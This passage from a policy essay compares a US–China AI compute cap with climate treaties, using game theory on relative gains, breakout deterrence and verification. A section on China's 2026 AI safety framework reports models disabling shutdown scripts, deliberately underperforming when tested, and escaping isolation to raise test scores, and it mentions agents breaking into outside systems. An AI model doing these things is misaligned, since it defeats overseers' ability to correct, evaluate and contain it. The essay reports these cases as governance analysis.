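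The resemblance to carbon dioxide is still loose. Each tonne of emissions almost certainly adds a little warming, whereas most escapes may do no harm abroad and one might do a great deal. A country can patch its computers against an attack but has no equivalent fix for its weather. Cuts by some countries reduce warming even if others do nothing, while a single careless developer could cause a disaster however careful the others were. National Law Review reports that the head of one leading laboratory thinks a more capable swarm could have caused catastrophic harm, a forecast that is no longer far-fetched after July.

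The rivalry itself adds a danger, according to *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026), an essay that *Foreign Policy* published in English. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, warns that a government might mistake another country's AI accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate before learning the truth. If the 700 agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Beijing would have had some reason to doubt an American explanation that nobody had ordered the break-in.

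### The dangers China names

Chinese authorities had described loss of control over AI before these events. According to The Straits Times, an official 2024 framework said that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, and the 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

On 14 September 2026 China released a third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260 is the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and it drew up the document under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. The preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself at an accelerating rate, perhaps beyond human prediction and control. A later passage says that models may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities and refuse instructions. It cites industry reports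 of three kinds of behaviour:

- A model altered or disabled a shutdown script so that it could carry on with its task.
- A model noticed that it was in a test and deliberately performed worse.
- A model broke out of isolation to raise its test score and entered real systems outside.

The third item closely matches the Hugging Face breach, although the passage does not name the company. The framework also warns that agents pursuing legitimate goals may launch cyberattacks on their own initiative, with little or no warning. American developers worry about much the same dangers.

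The same official document treats some of China's strategic grievances, along with common dangers, as safety risks. It lists certain countries' export controls as a danger to the supply of chips and software, and says uneven AI development is upsetting the balance of cyber capabilities. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, notes that an annex on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

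The framework is guidance rather than law. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that it gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to monitor a model during training. But in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law expects regulators to use the framework as a benchmark.

Chinese scholars tend to draw the distinction more openly. Xiao writes in the Tsinghua collection that no country wants to fall behind in AI, but that AI is also a source of systemic risk that no country can manage alone. Her colleague Sun Chenghao hopes that attention to cross-border risks could turn the two countries from technological competitors into "risk sharers". Qi calls the contest for military advantage zero-sum and says that fear of losing control makes joint management possible, but he doubts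 that recognising a shared risk is enough to stop the cycle of mutual suspicion.

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University says that AGI has the attributes of both a public good and a strategic asset. He argues that markets will underinvest in developing AGI and that the state must coordinate the work. He isn't describing a shared danger, so his argument supports the climate comparison less than it first appears to.

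Others have gone further. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who says there is no practical way yet to make superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and President Xi, who called in July for measures to "forestall loss of control". The institute, also the source of Scher and colleagues' draft, chose these statements to show that China might agree to a halt. By contrast, *AI Safety in China #24*, an issue of a specialist newsletter, describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety research group, takes a fair middle position in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. He thinks Chinese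 and American experts largely agree on what the risks are but differ on how to frame and rank them.

### Safety measures and capability limits

The United States and China share enough of the danger from AI compute that the second premise needs amending, but not every AI agreement is comparable to a climate treaty. The comparison depends on whether a measure reduces the danger without changing which country is stronger.

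Suppose that developers in each country have a 4 per cent chance per year of losing control of a system that then harms both countries. The chance of at least one such disaster in a year is 1 − 0.96², or just under 8 per cent. Suppose American researchers then find a better way to contain agents, which halves the risk wherever developers use it. If they keep it to themselves, the combined risk falls to about 6 per cent. If they share it with China, the risk falls to about 4 per cent. Sharing the method makes the United States safer, and American developers can still use it. Both countries benefit fully from the added safety, so it is a public good.

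Much of the safety work now under discussion is of this kind. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes secure infrastructure for testing models and the assessment of loss-of-control risks. Xiao proposes emergency contacts between the two governments. The Indian Express reported that after talks in September, the two governments agreed to open a new dialogue on AI and the United States proposed that each notify the other of certain incidents, measures that do not require either country to give up chips.

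A capability limit also makes both countries safer, but unlike a containment method, it requires each to give up something it could have used against the other. If the United States gives up a million chips, it can no longer use them for research or cyber operations, and China's remaining chips count for more. Zhao expects wider cooperation to stay difficult because safety is so closely tied to competition over chips and advanced models.

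His example is a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which proposed both slowing frontier development and blocking chip sales to China. Slowing development might make both countries safer, while blocking chip sales would preserve the American lead. According to CNA, a China Daily editorial called the American executives' appeals for a slowdown a "coordinated play" to keep the United States dominant. Yet the next day, China's foreign ministry called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and said that no country could find effective solutions alone (ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)).

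Some safety measures are harder to classify. A technique that makes agents follow instructions more reliably would reduce accidents, but it would also make military agents more useful. Joint tests of AI models' cyber skills would help both countries recognize a danger, but would also show each what the other's models can do. Governments could share a sandbox design or an incident report with little to lose, but they would have to weigh sharing such a technique or running joint tests much as they would weigh a compute cap.

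## Relative gains between near-peer rivals

The third premise, that near-peer rivals judge a compute cap by relative gains, comes from a dispute among American political scientists in the 1980s. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane argued in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) that states can cooperate for mutual benefit even though no world government enforces their promises. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988) that they had overlooked an obstacle. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they do not necessarily want to get ahead of others, but all fear that a partner will gain more from a deal and use the difference against them later.

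### Grieco's formula

Grieco expressed the idea as U = V − k(W − V). U is the deal's value to the state after adjusting for the gap in gains, V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between the two gains. If k is zero, the state considers only its own gain.

A state accepts a deal when U is positive. If its partner gains more (W > V), that requires V > k(W − V), or k < V/(W − V). If a deal is worth 3 to the leader and 1 to the follower, the follower's threshold is 1/(3 − 1) = 0.5. It refuses the deal if k is higher, even though the deal would leave it better off. If the gains were reversed, the leader would refuse above the same threshold.

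The condition can also be written as a limit on how lopsided a deal may be: W/V must be less than 1 + 1/k.

| Sensitivity (k) | Partner's gain at which a state gaining 1 starts to refuse |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 |

If both states have a k slightly above 0.5, each would reject a deal that gives the other three times as much, but both would still accept a wide range of unequal deals. The gains must be nearly equal only when k is much higher. A state with a k of 1 would also prefer a small deal worth 0.5 to each side to the larger one that gives it 1 and its rival 3.

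Grieco's formula is less strict than his written rule, which says that a state will decline, leave or sharply limit a deal if its partners gain relatively more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that the two can conflict. A state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 should refuse under the written rule, but with a sensitivity coefficient k of 0.7 the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts. Lieshout considered this a defect. It is more of an advantage for judging a compute cap, because the formula takes into account how sensitive the two governments are to relative gains, while the written rule does not allow for degrees.

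Grieco expected k to be higher when the partner is a long-standing adversary, when the issue is security, when the state's own power has been declining, and when the gains convert easily into capabilities or influence elsewhere. Nearly all of these conditions apply to the United States and China, though decline applies mainly to the United States, whose advantage over China has shrunk for forty years. But nobody has measured k for either government, and it would be circular to infer a high k from a refusal to cooperate and then use it to explain that refusal.

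### What happens without a deal

Lieshout's other objection matters more for AI. He argued that a state should measure its gains against where it would be without the deal, which may not be where it is today. A state facing certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more.

Suppose a cap would spare each country a loss of 10 from a shared disaster. The gains in the earlier deal then rise to 13 for the leader and 11 for the follower. The gap is still 2, but the follower's threshold rises from 0.5 to 11/2, or 5.5. A large enough common danger can therefore lead even a state that is very sensitive to the gap to accept an unequal cap.

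This argument works only if the government that gains less believes in the danger. For officials who put the danger at zero, the threshold returns to 0.5. The danger also counts in favour of a cap only to the extent that less burdensome measures could not remove it. If incident reports and better containment could avert 8 of the 10, the cap would avert only 2, and the threshold would fall to 1.5.

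The alternative to a cap is also likely to be a race that one side is winning. For example, the leader might gain 5 and the follower 1 without a deal, and 3 and 1 with one, before counting any disaster. The deal leaves the follower's own gain unchanged but halves the gap, so any follower with a k above zero wants it. The leader loses 2 outright and half its advantage, so it signs only if it values avoiding the disaster at more than 2 + 2k, which is 4 when k is 1. The AI Futures Project uses this reasoning to explain why China would accept an enforced tie, and it makes the United States the more reluctant party. This example applies only if China expects to keep losing ground; if it expected to catch up, it would have less reason to sign.

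### Two powers or two hundred

Snidal gives the standard reply to Grieco on how the number of states affects the importance of relative gains. In his game-theory models, relative gains quickly matter less as states are added, unless a few states are much more important than the rest.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a treaty gives every party a gain of 1, except for one rival that gains 3, and each state compares itself with the average of the others. With n states, the average gap is 2/(n − 1), so a state refuses only if k exceeds (n − 1)/2. This threshold is 0.5 for two states, 4.5 for ten, and 99.5 for 200, which is roughly the number of parties to the climate treaties. By this calculation, almost no government would reject a climate treaty because one rival gained more from it.

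The calculation depends on each state caring equally about all the others, but the United States worries more about China than about Portugal. If half its concern is about China and the rest is spread thinly, the threshold in the 200-party treaty drops from 99.5 to 1. In practice, climate policy is also partly a bargain among a few states. China, the United States, India and the European Union together produce around 60 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, and the formula that softened CBDR at Paris came from a joint American and Chinese announcement. Snidal's exception for important states therefore covers much of climate politics.

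AI compute is even more concentrated, with about 82 per cent of it in two countries, so a third party's gains would do little to draw either country's attention from the other. But comparing 200 climate parties with two AI powers exaggerates the difference in the number of major players. If relative gains matter much more for compute than for carbon, the main reason must be what a state can do with those gains.

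### When a gain can become force

Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, argues that the old debate over absolute and relative gains obscures more than it clarifies, because any division of a good is relative. In his example of a dispute between India and China, the status quo lets China keep what it has and gives India less than it wants, even if goodwill follows. He recommends the work of Robert Powell, who changed the question from what states care about to what circumstances make them care about relative gains.

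Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) models two states that each want only to be as well off as possible. They first decide whether to cooperate. Either may then attack the other, with better odds if it gained more from cooperating. Cooperation breaks down when fighting would do little enough damage to make an attack worthwhile, because neither state can safely let the other pull ahead. If fighting would be so destructive that neither would attack, they cooperate and accept unequal gains.

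Powell's idea suggests a way to interpret k. Suppose losing a later confrontation would lower the follower's payoff by 50, and each unit of gap makes that loss 2 percentage points more likely. Each unit then lowers the follower's expected payoff by 0.02 × 50 = 1, so the follower behaves as if k were 1 and refuses the three-to-one deal. If nuclear deterrence cuts the added risk per unit to half a percentage point, k is 0.25 and the follower accepts.

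Extra chips would change the odds in a US–China confrontation far more than a lighter climate target would. This difference distinguishes compute caps from climate targets better than the number of countries involved does.

The best objection to the third premise also comes from Powell's argument. If nuclear deterrence rules out force between the United States and China, two governments of the kind Powell describes could agree to an unequal cap. But deterrence works much less well against sabotage, theft or economic pressure. The two governments are therefore likely to be less sensitive to relative gains over compute than rivals who could conquer each other, but still much more sensitive than they are over climate.

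The theorists left the matter unsettled. In a 1993 exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. He considered Powell's model constructive but said it left out other important reasons states might be sensitive to relative gains.

### Whether the two are near-peers

China is a near-peer in AI models. If American developers stopped for a year and Chinese developers kept up their pace, China's lag of six to eight months would become a lead of four to six months. This probably overstates China's gain, because its developers learn from American releases, but China could still plausibly take the lead within a year or two.

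China is not a near-peer of the United States in chips, and no modest change would put it ahead. If an agreement let China buy the equivalent of another million H100s, increasing its stock by half, the American advantage would shrink from seven to one to a little under five to one.

The answer therefore depends on what a cap limits. A cap on training runs mainly affects competition in AI models, where the two countries are close. A cap on total chips affects competition in which the United States is far ahead, and Lieshout argues that states care less about who gains more when their capabilities differ greatly. If he is right, the United States should be fairly relaxed about Chinese gains in chips.

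American conduct does not fit that prediction, since Washington has restricted chip sales to China for years. American officials probably expect more chips to produce better models and more working agents later, so a big lead in hardware does not reassure them while their lead in models is short. China also seems to have no reason to be indifferent to a seven-to-one disadvantage. Lieshout's argument concerns a state's capabilities as a whole, and the two countries are close on that measure. Both have nuclear weapons, and China's economy is nearly two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates and larger after adjusting for prices. It is therefore fair to call them near-peer rivals, even though they are far apart in hardware.

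Closeness in power gives each state less time to respond, but it is not dangerous in itself. Powell (1996) argued that the risk of war depends on how far the distribution of power differs from the existing division of benefits. When the two match, neither state can expect to win enough by fighting to outweigh its losses. This is hard to apply to a compute cap because nobody knows which measure of AI power to use. Terms that look fair by chip count would look unfair to a government that counts models, and the balance of power may shift while the cap is in force.

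### Why two rivals might cooperate

Axelrod and Keohane argued that cooperation depends on how far the parties' interests overlap, how much they care about the future, and how many of them there are. Two of these factors favor a compute cap between the United States and China. Only two parties are involved, and their interests overlap a great deal if uncontrolled AI threatens both.

Cooperation is easier among fewer countries because each knows who cheated and can punish the cheat directly. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, explains that larger groups find it harder to identify shared interests, spot violators and punish them. Barrett, in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, showed that about 200 countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing treaty only when the gains from cooperating are small. This is discouraging for the climate but no obstacle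 to a cap between two powers. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, finds that two fully informed states that can keep their promises always have some deal that both prefer to war, while three may not. The United States and China meet neither condition very well, since each keeps its best AI work secret and neither can bind its future leaders.

A repeated game shows how the two theories fit together. Suppose that each year both countries get a payoff of 3 if they keep to a cap and 1 if they race. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0, and both race every year after that. Let w be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year. Keeping to the cap is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, so w must be at least 0.5. With Grieco's k included, the cheating country values its 5 at 5 + 5k, because it also opens a gap of 5, and the required weight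 becomes (2 + 5k)/(4 + 5k). That is about 0.69 when k is 0.5 and 0.86 when k is 2. Concern for relative gains makes the cap harder to sustain, but two patient governments could still sustain it if the cheated country can still respond the next year.

Patience can also delay an agreement. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) argues that the more states value future payoffs, the more reason they have to keep an agreement, but also to hold out for better terms before signing. If a larger share of chips brings a state 1 unit of benefit a year, it brings 2 units under a two-year cap and about 10 under a ten-year cap. Both governments would therefore have reason to bargain longer over a plan on the scale of Plan A, perhaps while the danger grew.

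Axelrod and Keohane belong to the neoliberal institutionalist school. Grieco, a realist, set out where its expectations differ from those of realism. The table applies these differences to a compute cap.

| Feature of the cap | Institutionalists expect states to prefer | Realists expect states to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | Few, so that each can trace and punish cheating | More, so that gains on some partners can make up for losses to others |
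| Duration | Long, so that cheating costs a state many years of benefits | Short or easy to leave, in case a small yearly gap builds up |
| Links to trade or other fields | Many, because each adds a reason to comply | Few, because an advantage in one field can spread to the next |

Institutionalists would expect the hardest talks about a cap to be over verification, and a shared fear of losing control might be enough to get the two governments to negotiate. Realists would expect the hardest talks to be over how much compute each side keeps, and would expect no cap at all if the terms let either side pull ahead. Grieco remarked in 1988 that institutionalists would find the most convincing proof of their theory in military dealings between East and West, where it was least likely to succeed. A compute cap between Washington and Beijing is a close modern equivalent. Neither government has proposed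 one, so both schools would expect there to be no cap so far, but a working cap would be strong evidence for the institutionalists.

One such case is the Cold War agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union, then near-peers, froze their land-based missile launchers at 1,054 and about 1,600 respectively. The United States could accept the smaller number partly because it had more warheads and because the deal left out bombers, where it was well ahead. As a realist would expect, the agreement was to last only five years. The Senate still objected to the imbalance and asked that any later treaty not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. Relative gains clearly mattered to both governments, but both signed the agreement. The third premise is sound if it means that near-peers will fight hard over who gains more from a cap, but it does not follow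 that they will refuse one.

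## Free-riding on a climate treaty and breaking out of a compute cap

Before signing either kind of agreement, a government has to consider what it would lose if it complied and its partner cheated. The two cases have the same structure in simple models, but they differ in why a state would cheat and how long the complying state has to respond.

### Two prisoner's dilemmas

Suppose two countries each decide whether to cut emissions. A country that cuts pays 5, and its cut gives each country a benefit of 3. If both cut, each receives 6 and pays 5, for a net gain of 1. If neither cuts, both get 0. If only one cuts, it receives 3 and pays 5, for a net loss of 2, while the free-rider receives 3 and pays nothing.

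This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both comply than if both cheat. Here a country gains 2 by not cutting emissions, whether the other country cuts them (3 instead of 1) or not (0 instead of −2).

Gan models an agreement to pause frontier AI as a game with the same structure. Each country either pauses or secretly carries on.

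| Outcome for one country | Climate example | Gan's AI example |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats while the other complies | 3 | 3.2 |
| Both comply | 1 | 2.5 |
| Neither complies | 0 | 1.0 |
| It complies while the other cheats | −2 | 0.6 |

The two columns use different units, so it makes sense to compare numbers only within a column. Gan's payoffs depend on the following inputs, which are the same for both countries:

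- Y = 1 is what a country values about surviving, apart from strategic control.
- Z = 4 is the additional value of having strategic control to itself.
- χ = ½ is the share of that control it has if both pause or both race.
- p₀ = 0.1, p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.4 are the chances of a catastrophe when neither, one or both of the countries advance.
- c = 0.8 and d = 0.2 are the costs of advancing and of pausing.

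A catastrophe destroys the value of both survival and control, so each payoff is what a country would have if it survived, times its chance of surviving, minus its costs:

- Both pause: (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.
- One breaks out and the other does not respond: (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.
- Both race: (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.
- One waits while its rival advances: (1 − p₁)Y − d = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

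### Where the temptation comes from

The free-rider in the climate example saves the 5 that a cut would cost and gives up the 3 it would have gained from that cut. The complying country also misses out on 3, but the free-rider gains none of that. A country would have the same reason to free-ride on its closest ally.

Breaking out of a compute cap costs the cheating country money. In Gan's example, it spends an extra 0.6 on development and accepts a greater risk of catastrophe, which lowers its payoff by another 0.3. In return, it takes the other country's half of strategic control, worth 1.6 after allowing for the chance of catastrophe. Its payoff rises by 0.7, from 2.5 to 3.2. The complying country loses 1.9, with 1.6 from the loss of control and 0.3 from the added risk.

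The calculation below varies only Z and keeps Gan's other inputs, to show how much of the temptation depends on control. Gan did not do this calculation himself.

| Value of control (Z) | Both pause | Breaks out | Both race | Waits while rival advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2.4 | 1.78 | 1.92 | 0.52 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

If control is worth nothing (Z = 0), pausing is best whatever the rival does. Breaking out is better than a mutual pause only when 0.8Z is greater than 0.7 + 0.45Z, which means Z must be above 2. When Z is between 2 and about 2.67, a country would break out against a paused rival but would rather wait than race against one that was already advancing. Racing is better than waiting only when Z is above about 2.67, and the game then becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government with a Z that high values strategic control more than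 two and a half times as much as everything else about surviving. Some governments may, but Gan says that no evidence guides his values for Y and Z.

The result for Z = 0 also depends partly on the model giving AI development no separate civilian benefit. Without strategic control, development brings only cost and danger, so neither country wants it. The result can change if a country that advances also gains B from better medicine and faster growth, provided there is no catastrophe. With Z still at 0, a breakout then yields 0.8B and a mutual pause yields 0.7, so cheating becomes tempting once B is above 0.875. The game is a full prisoner's dilemma when B is between about 1.33 and 1.5, and above 1.5 both countries would rather race than pause.

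A country that cheated on a compute cap to pursue medicine and growth would be much closer to a climate free-rider. It would expose its partner to more danger, but its aim would be to avoid a sacrifice rather than to gain power over its partner. The contrast between free-riding and breaking out therefore depends on governments wanting frontier AI largely for strategic reasons.

Some models assume rivalry from the start. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. If ψ is 1 and both states have a capability of 10, each scores 0. If one secretly advances to 12, the other's score falls to −2, though its own capability is unchanged. The climate example has no such term, but because the AI model assumes rivalry, it is not evidence of how strongly governments feel it.

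Other writers doubt that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, who call it a trust dilemma because racing is so dangerous that restraint is best for each side as long as the other side is also restrained. Gan's formulas can produce this result too. If the chance of catastrophe from a single secret project is 0.35 instead of 0.2, a breakout yields a payoff of 2.45, slightly less than a mutual pause, while racing is still better than waiting if the other side races. Each country would then want to do whatever the other did, and inspections would mainly reassure them. But a government would have to believe that its own secret project was nearly as dangerous as an open race, in which the chance of catastrophe is 0.4, and officials who trust their own engineers may not believe that.

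### How long the complying state has to respond

Canada's Kyoto target was 6 per cent below its 1990 emissions, but its emissions were well above that level when it announced in December 2011 that it would leave the protocol. The other parties had expected this for years from Canada's annual reports, and none needed to respond quickly. Even five years of extra emissions at a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly twice Canada's annual total, would warm the world by only about 0.002°C.

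A country that discovers a free-rider can also stop making its own cuts. In the climate example, this raises its payoff from −2 to 0. If it takes several years to notice, it loses something each year but can still respond.

In Gan's model, a country that discovers a breakout in time restarts its own development and gets the racing payoff of 1.0. If it discovers the breakout too late, it gets 0.6. When the follower cheats, the leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart.

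Gan starts with a follower six months behind and gives it 12 months to catch up. It needs longer than its original lag because it has been learning from the leader. The model attributes 81 per cent of its initial progress to this, and there is less to learn as it gets closer to a leader that has stopped. (The 81 per cent comes from fitting the model to those assumptions, so it isn't a measurement of Chinese AI.)

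The window shrinks during the pause because Gan assumes that total compute keeps doubling every six months. A country that breaks out a year into the pause takes 8.6 months to catch up, and one that breaks out after two years takes 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries' models looks the same throughout, so it is a poor guide to how much time the leader has.

A cap on the total stock of chips would remove this cause of shrinkage by stopping the growth of compute, but a pause like the one in Plan A would not, because the stock keeps growing. Even under a stock cap, the follower could shorten the window by secretly developing better algorithms.

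#### What it takes to deter a breakout

Monitoring deters a breakout if the chance of detection is high enough to make cheating no better than complying. A country that cheats gets 1.0 if the other side detects it in time and 3.2 otherwise. With a 32 per cent chance of timely detection, its average payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for complying.

If monitoring would detect a breakout at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of detection within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to reach about 32% within 12 months, m has to be about 0.032, or one detection every 31 months on average. For a window of w months, m has to be at least 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the required detection rate.

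Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m for each country. Since each gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, neither will accept an m above 0.056. The window therefore has to be at least 6.9 months, and in this example it becomes shorter than that at month 18.9 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement last until month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. At the original cost, the agreement can last until month 25.5 if both countries commit to the same verified safety research, because this makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both.

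A security ministry would probably find this standard of deterrence too weak, because a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. The two countries would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause to cut that figure to 10 per cent. By Gan's figures, that monitoring would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

#### Restarting in time

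The dates above also assume that the complying country can restart at once. If restarting takes one month, the agreement lasts until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9. For a country that would have to build new facilities, the construction times in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) are a useful guide. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt centre allows 12. The paper therefore recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, which should let the signatories stay ahead of an outside country that has acquired enough chips to rival them and is starting to build.

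With a four-month delay, Gan's model would support cooperation for only about the first four months of the pause. A country that kept its machines intact under a cap could probably restart much sooner, so an agreement to dismantle both sides' chips would also weaken their ability to respond to a breakout.

The threat to restart must also be credible. In the climate example, a country that stops cutting emissions because its partner has cheated saves money. A country that restarts AI development raises the risk of catastrophe for both countries. In Gan's main example, it is still better off restarting, with a payoff of 1.0 instead of 0.6. But when he uses the much higher risks from his simulations, where a race has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting. Its threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then works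 only until month 10.4. A government that strongly fears AI therefore has a reason to sign a cap but can be less willing to enforce it.

#### What counts as losing

Gan's main example makes the strong assumption that the leader has lost its position once the follower passes its paused models. In one of his simulations, the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months. The follower gets ahead, but the leader is still the first to reach AI better than top human experts, less than four months after restarting. The leader catches up because its research is much faster and the follower has nobody left to learn from once it is in front. Such a breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do lasting harm, for instance through sabotage.

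### Rivals that are nearly equal

If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, Gan calculates that its catch-up time falls from 12.0 months to 4.4. Deterring the follower then requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

That comparison changes two things at once, because the equal-compute follower also learns nothing from the leader. A follower that learns nothing and has only half the leader's compute catches up in six months. With equal compute, it needs 4.4 months instead of six because both countries' research capacity has been growing, so it makes the same progress faster than the leader did.

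At Gan's original price for monitoring, deterring a follower with equal compute would cost each country about 2.3, more than the 1.5 it gains, so the agreement could not begin. At half that price, deterrence would cost about 1.2, and the agreement could begin. The price of monitoring therefore matters more between near-equals, where it can determine whether an agreement starts.

Gan's formula for a follower that learns nothing from the leader gives a catch-up time of about 10 to 12 months with the earlier working figures for China, a seventh of the American compute and a lag of six to eight months. Gan doesn't make this calculation either, and it assumes that Chinese researchers use their chips as efficiently as American researchers do. Whatever they learned from existing American models would shorten the time. Still, the result suggests that the hardware gap gives the United States a longer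 response window than the gap between the models implies.

If the two countries' models were already equal, a breakout would put the cheat ahead immediately, so Gan has to ask how big a lead would be decisive. If the cheat needed to make as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, the agreement could last until month 12.4. If six months' worth were enough, the agreement could not begin.

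Gan chose the inputs behind all these results for illustration, so the exact months should not guide policy. Two broader findings are more reliable: a country with more compute can catch up faster, and a shorter window requires closer monitoring. Neither depends on the exact value of Z or the price of an inspection.

### What inspectors might learn

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the security risk created by closer monitoring. An agreement needs enough inspection to detect cheating, but inspectors may also learn things that help their own side in a war or an arms race. If detecting cheating takes more access than a state can safely give, no level of inspection will satisfy both governments. If inspections carried no security risk, a deal would always be possible in their model, however tempting it was to cheat, because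 the two sides could make inspections as close as necessary.

Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that protected him. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and inspectors could have learned how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

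The limits in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 worked without inspectors because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them in the yards. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* nevertheless cites that treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as warnings against any binding AI agreement. R Street says both failed because it was easy to defect and difficult to verify compliance, which put the party that honoured the agreement at a disadvantage. Difficult verification does not explain the naval case, since Japan announced its withdrawal openly in 1934 and the United States had time to outbuild it.

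The biological weapons case supports R Street's argument better. The Soviet Union began a vast secret programme soon after signing the treaty, and Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. But more than 15 years of undetected cheating gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage over the United States, which still had its nuclear weapons.

Inspection can also cause disputes in climate talks. At Copenhagen in 2009, China resisted outside checks on its emission cuts as an intrusion on its sovereignty. But such checks pose little security risk, because knowing how much coal a power station burns would do little to help an enemy attack the country.

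#### Counting chips without reading code

Whether a compute cap needs intrusive inspection depends partly on the size of the smallest hidden data centre that could break it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellites reliably find facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the training speed assumed earlier for an H100, 10,000 of them would reach Scher and colleagues' proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days, so satellites alone could not enforce a limit that low.

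Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips to be easier because so few factories make them. They also expect monitored facilities to remain controllable because inspectors could cut the power as a last resort. Finding undeclared chips that a country already has is the first task to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. Epoch AI used public records and other sources to trace about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, leaving several million unaccounted for or only loosely attributed.

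Vaynman and Volpe (2023) are pessimistic about controlling AI. In *Dual Use Deception*, they studied 24 military technologies and found that arms control almost always failed when a technology was both widely used and hard to tell apart from its civilian version. They expect AI to fall into this group because inspectors could not tell civilian from military systems without seeing secrets, an argument they also make in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

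A compute cap would avoid some of this difficulty, because inspectors would need to know how many chips a country has and how much training it does with them, but not what every model is for. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest restricting the data links between small groups of chips. The chips could still run models for users but could not efficiently train a large model together, and inspectors could check the links without seeing any code. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe network monitors and power sensors designed to check how chips are being used while keeping models and data confidential.

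The 1987 treaty that banned land-based intermediate-range missiles is a precedent for this. American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept such inspections of their own sites. Coe and Vaynman describe how negotiators later agreed on a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

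Most of the equivalent tools for AI are not ready. Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably evade the technical checks until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections can often replace missing technology, which would make an early agreement possible but also give foreign inspectors more access to sensitive buildings.

Gan counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out this security cost. If each country considered the exposure as costly as the inspections, the total cost of monitoring would double, and no agreement could then hold in his example, even on the first day. A confidential sensor that halved the cost would make the agreement last longer, so better monitoring technology might do more for a compute cap than a stronger promise to comply.

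### Harm that nobody can undo

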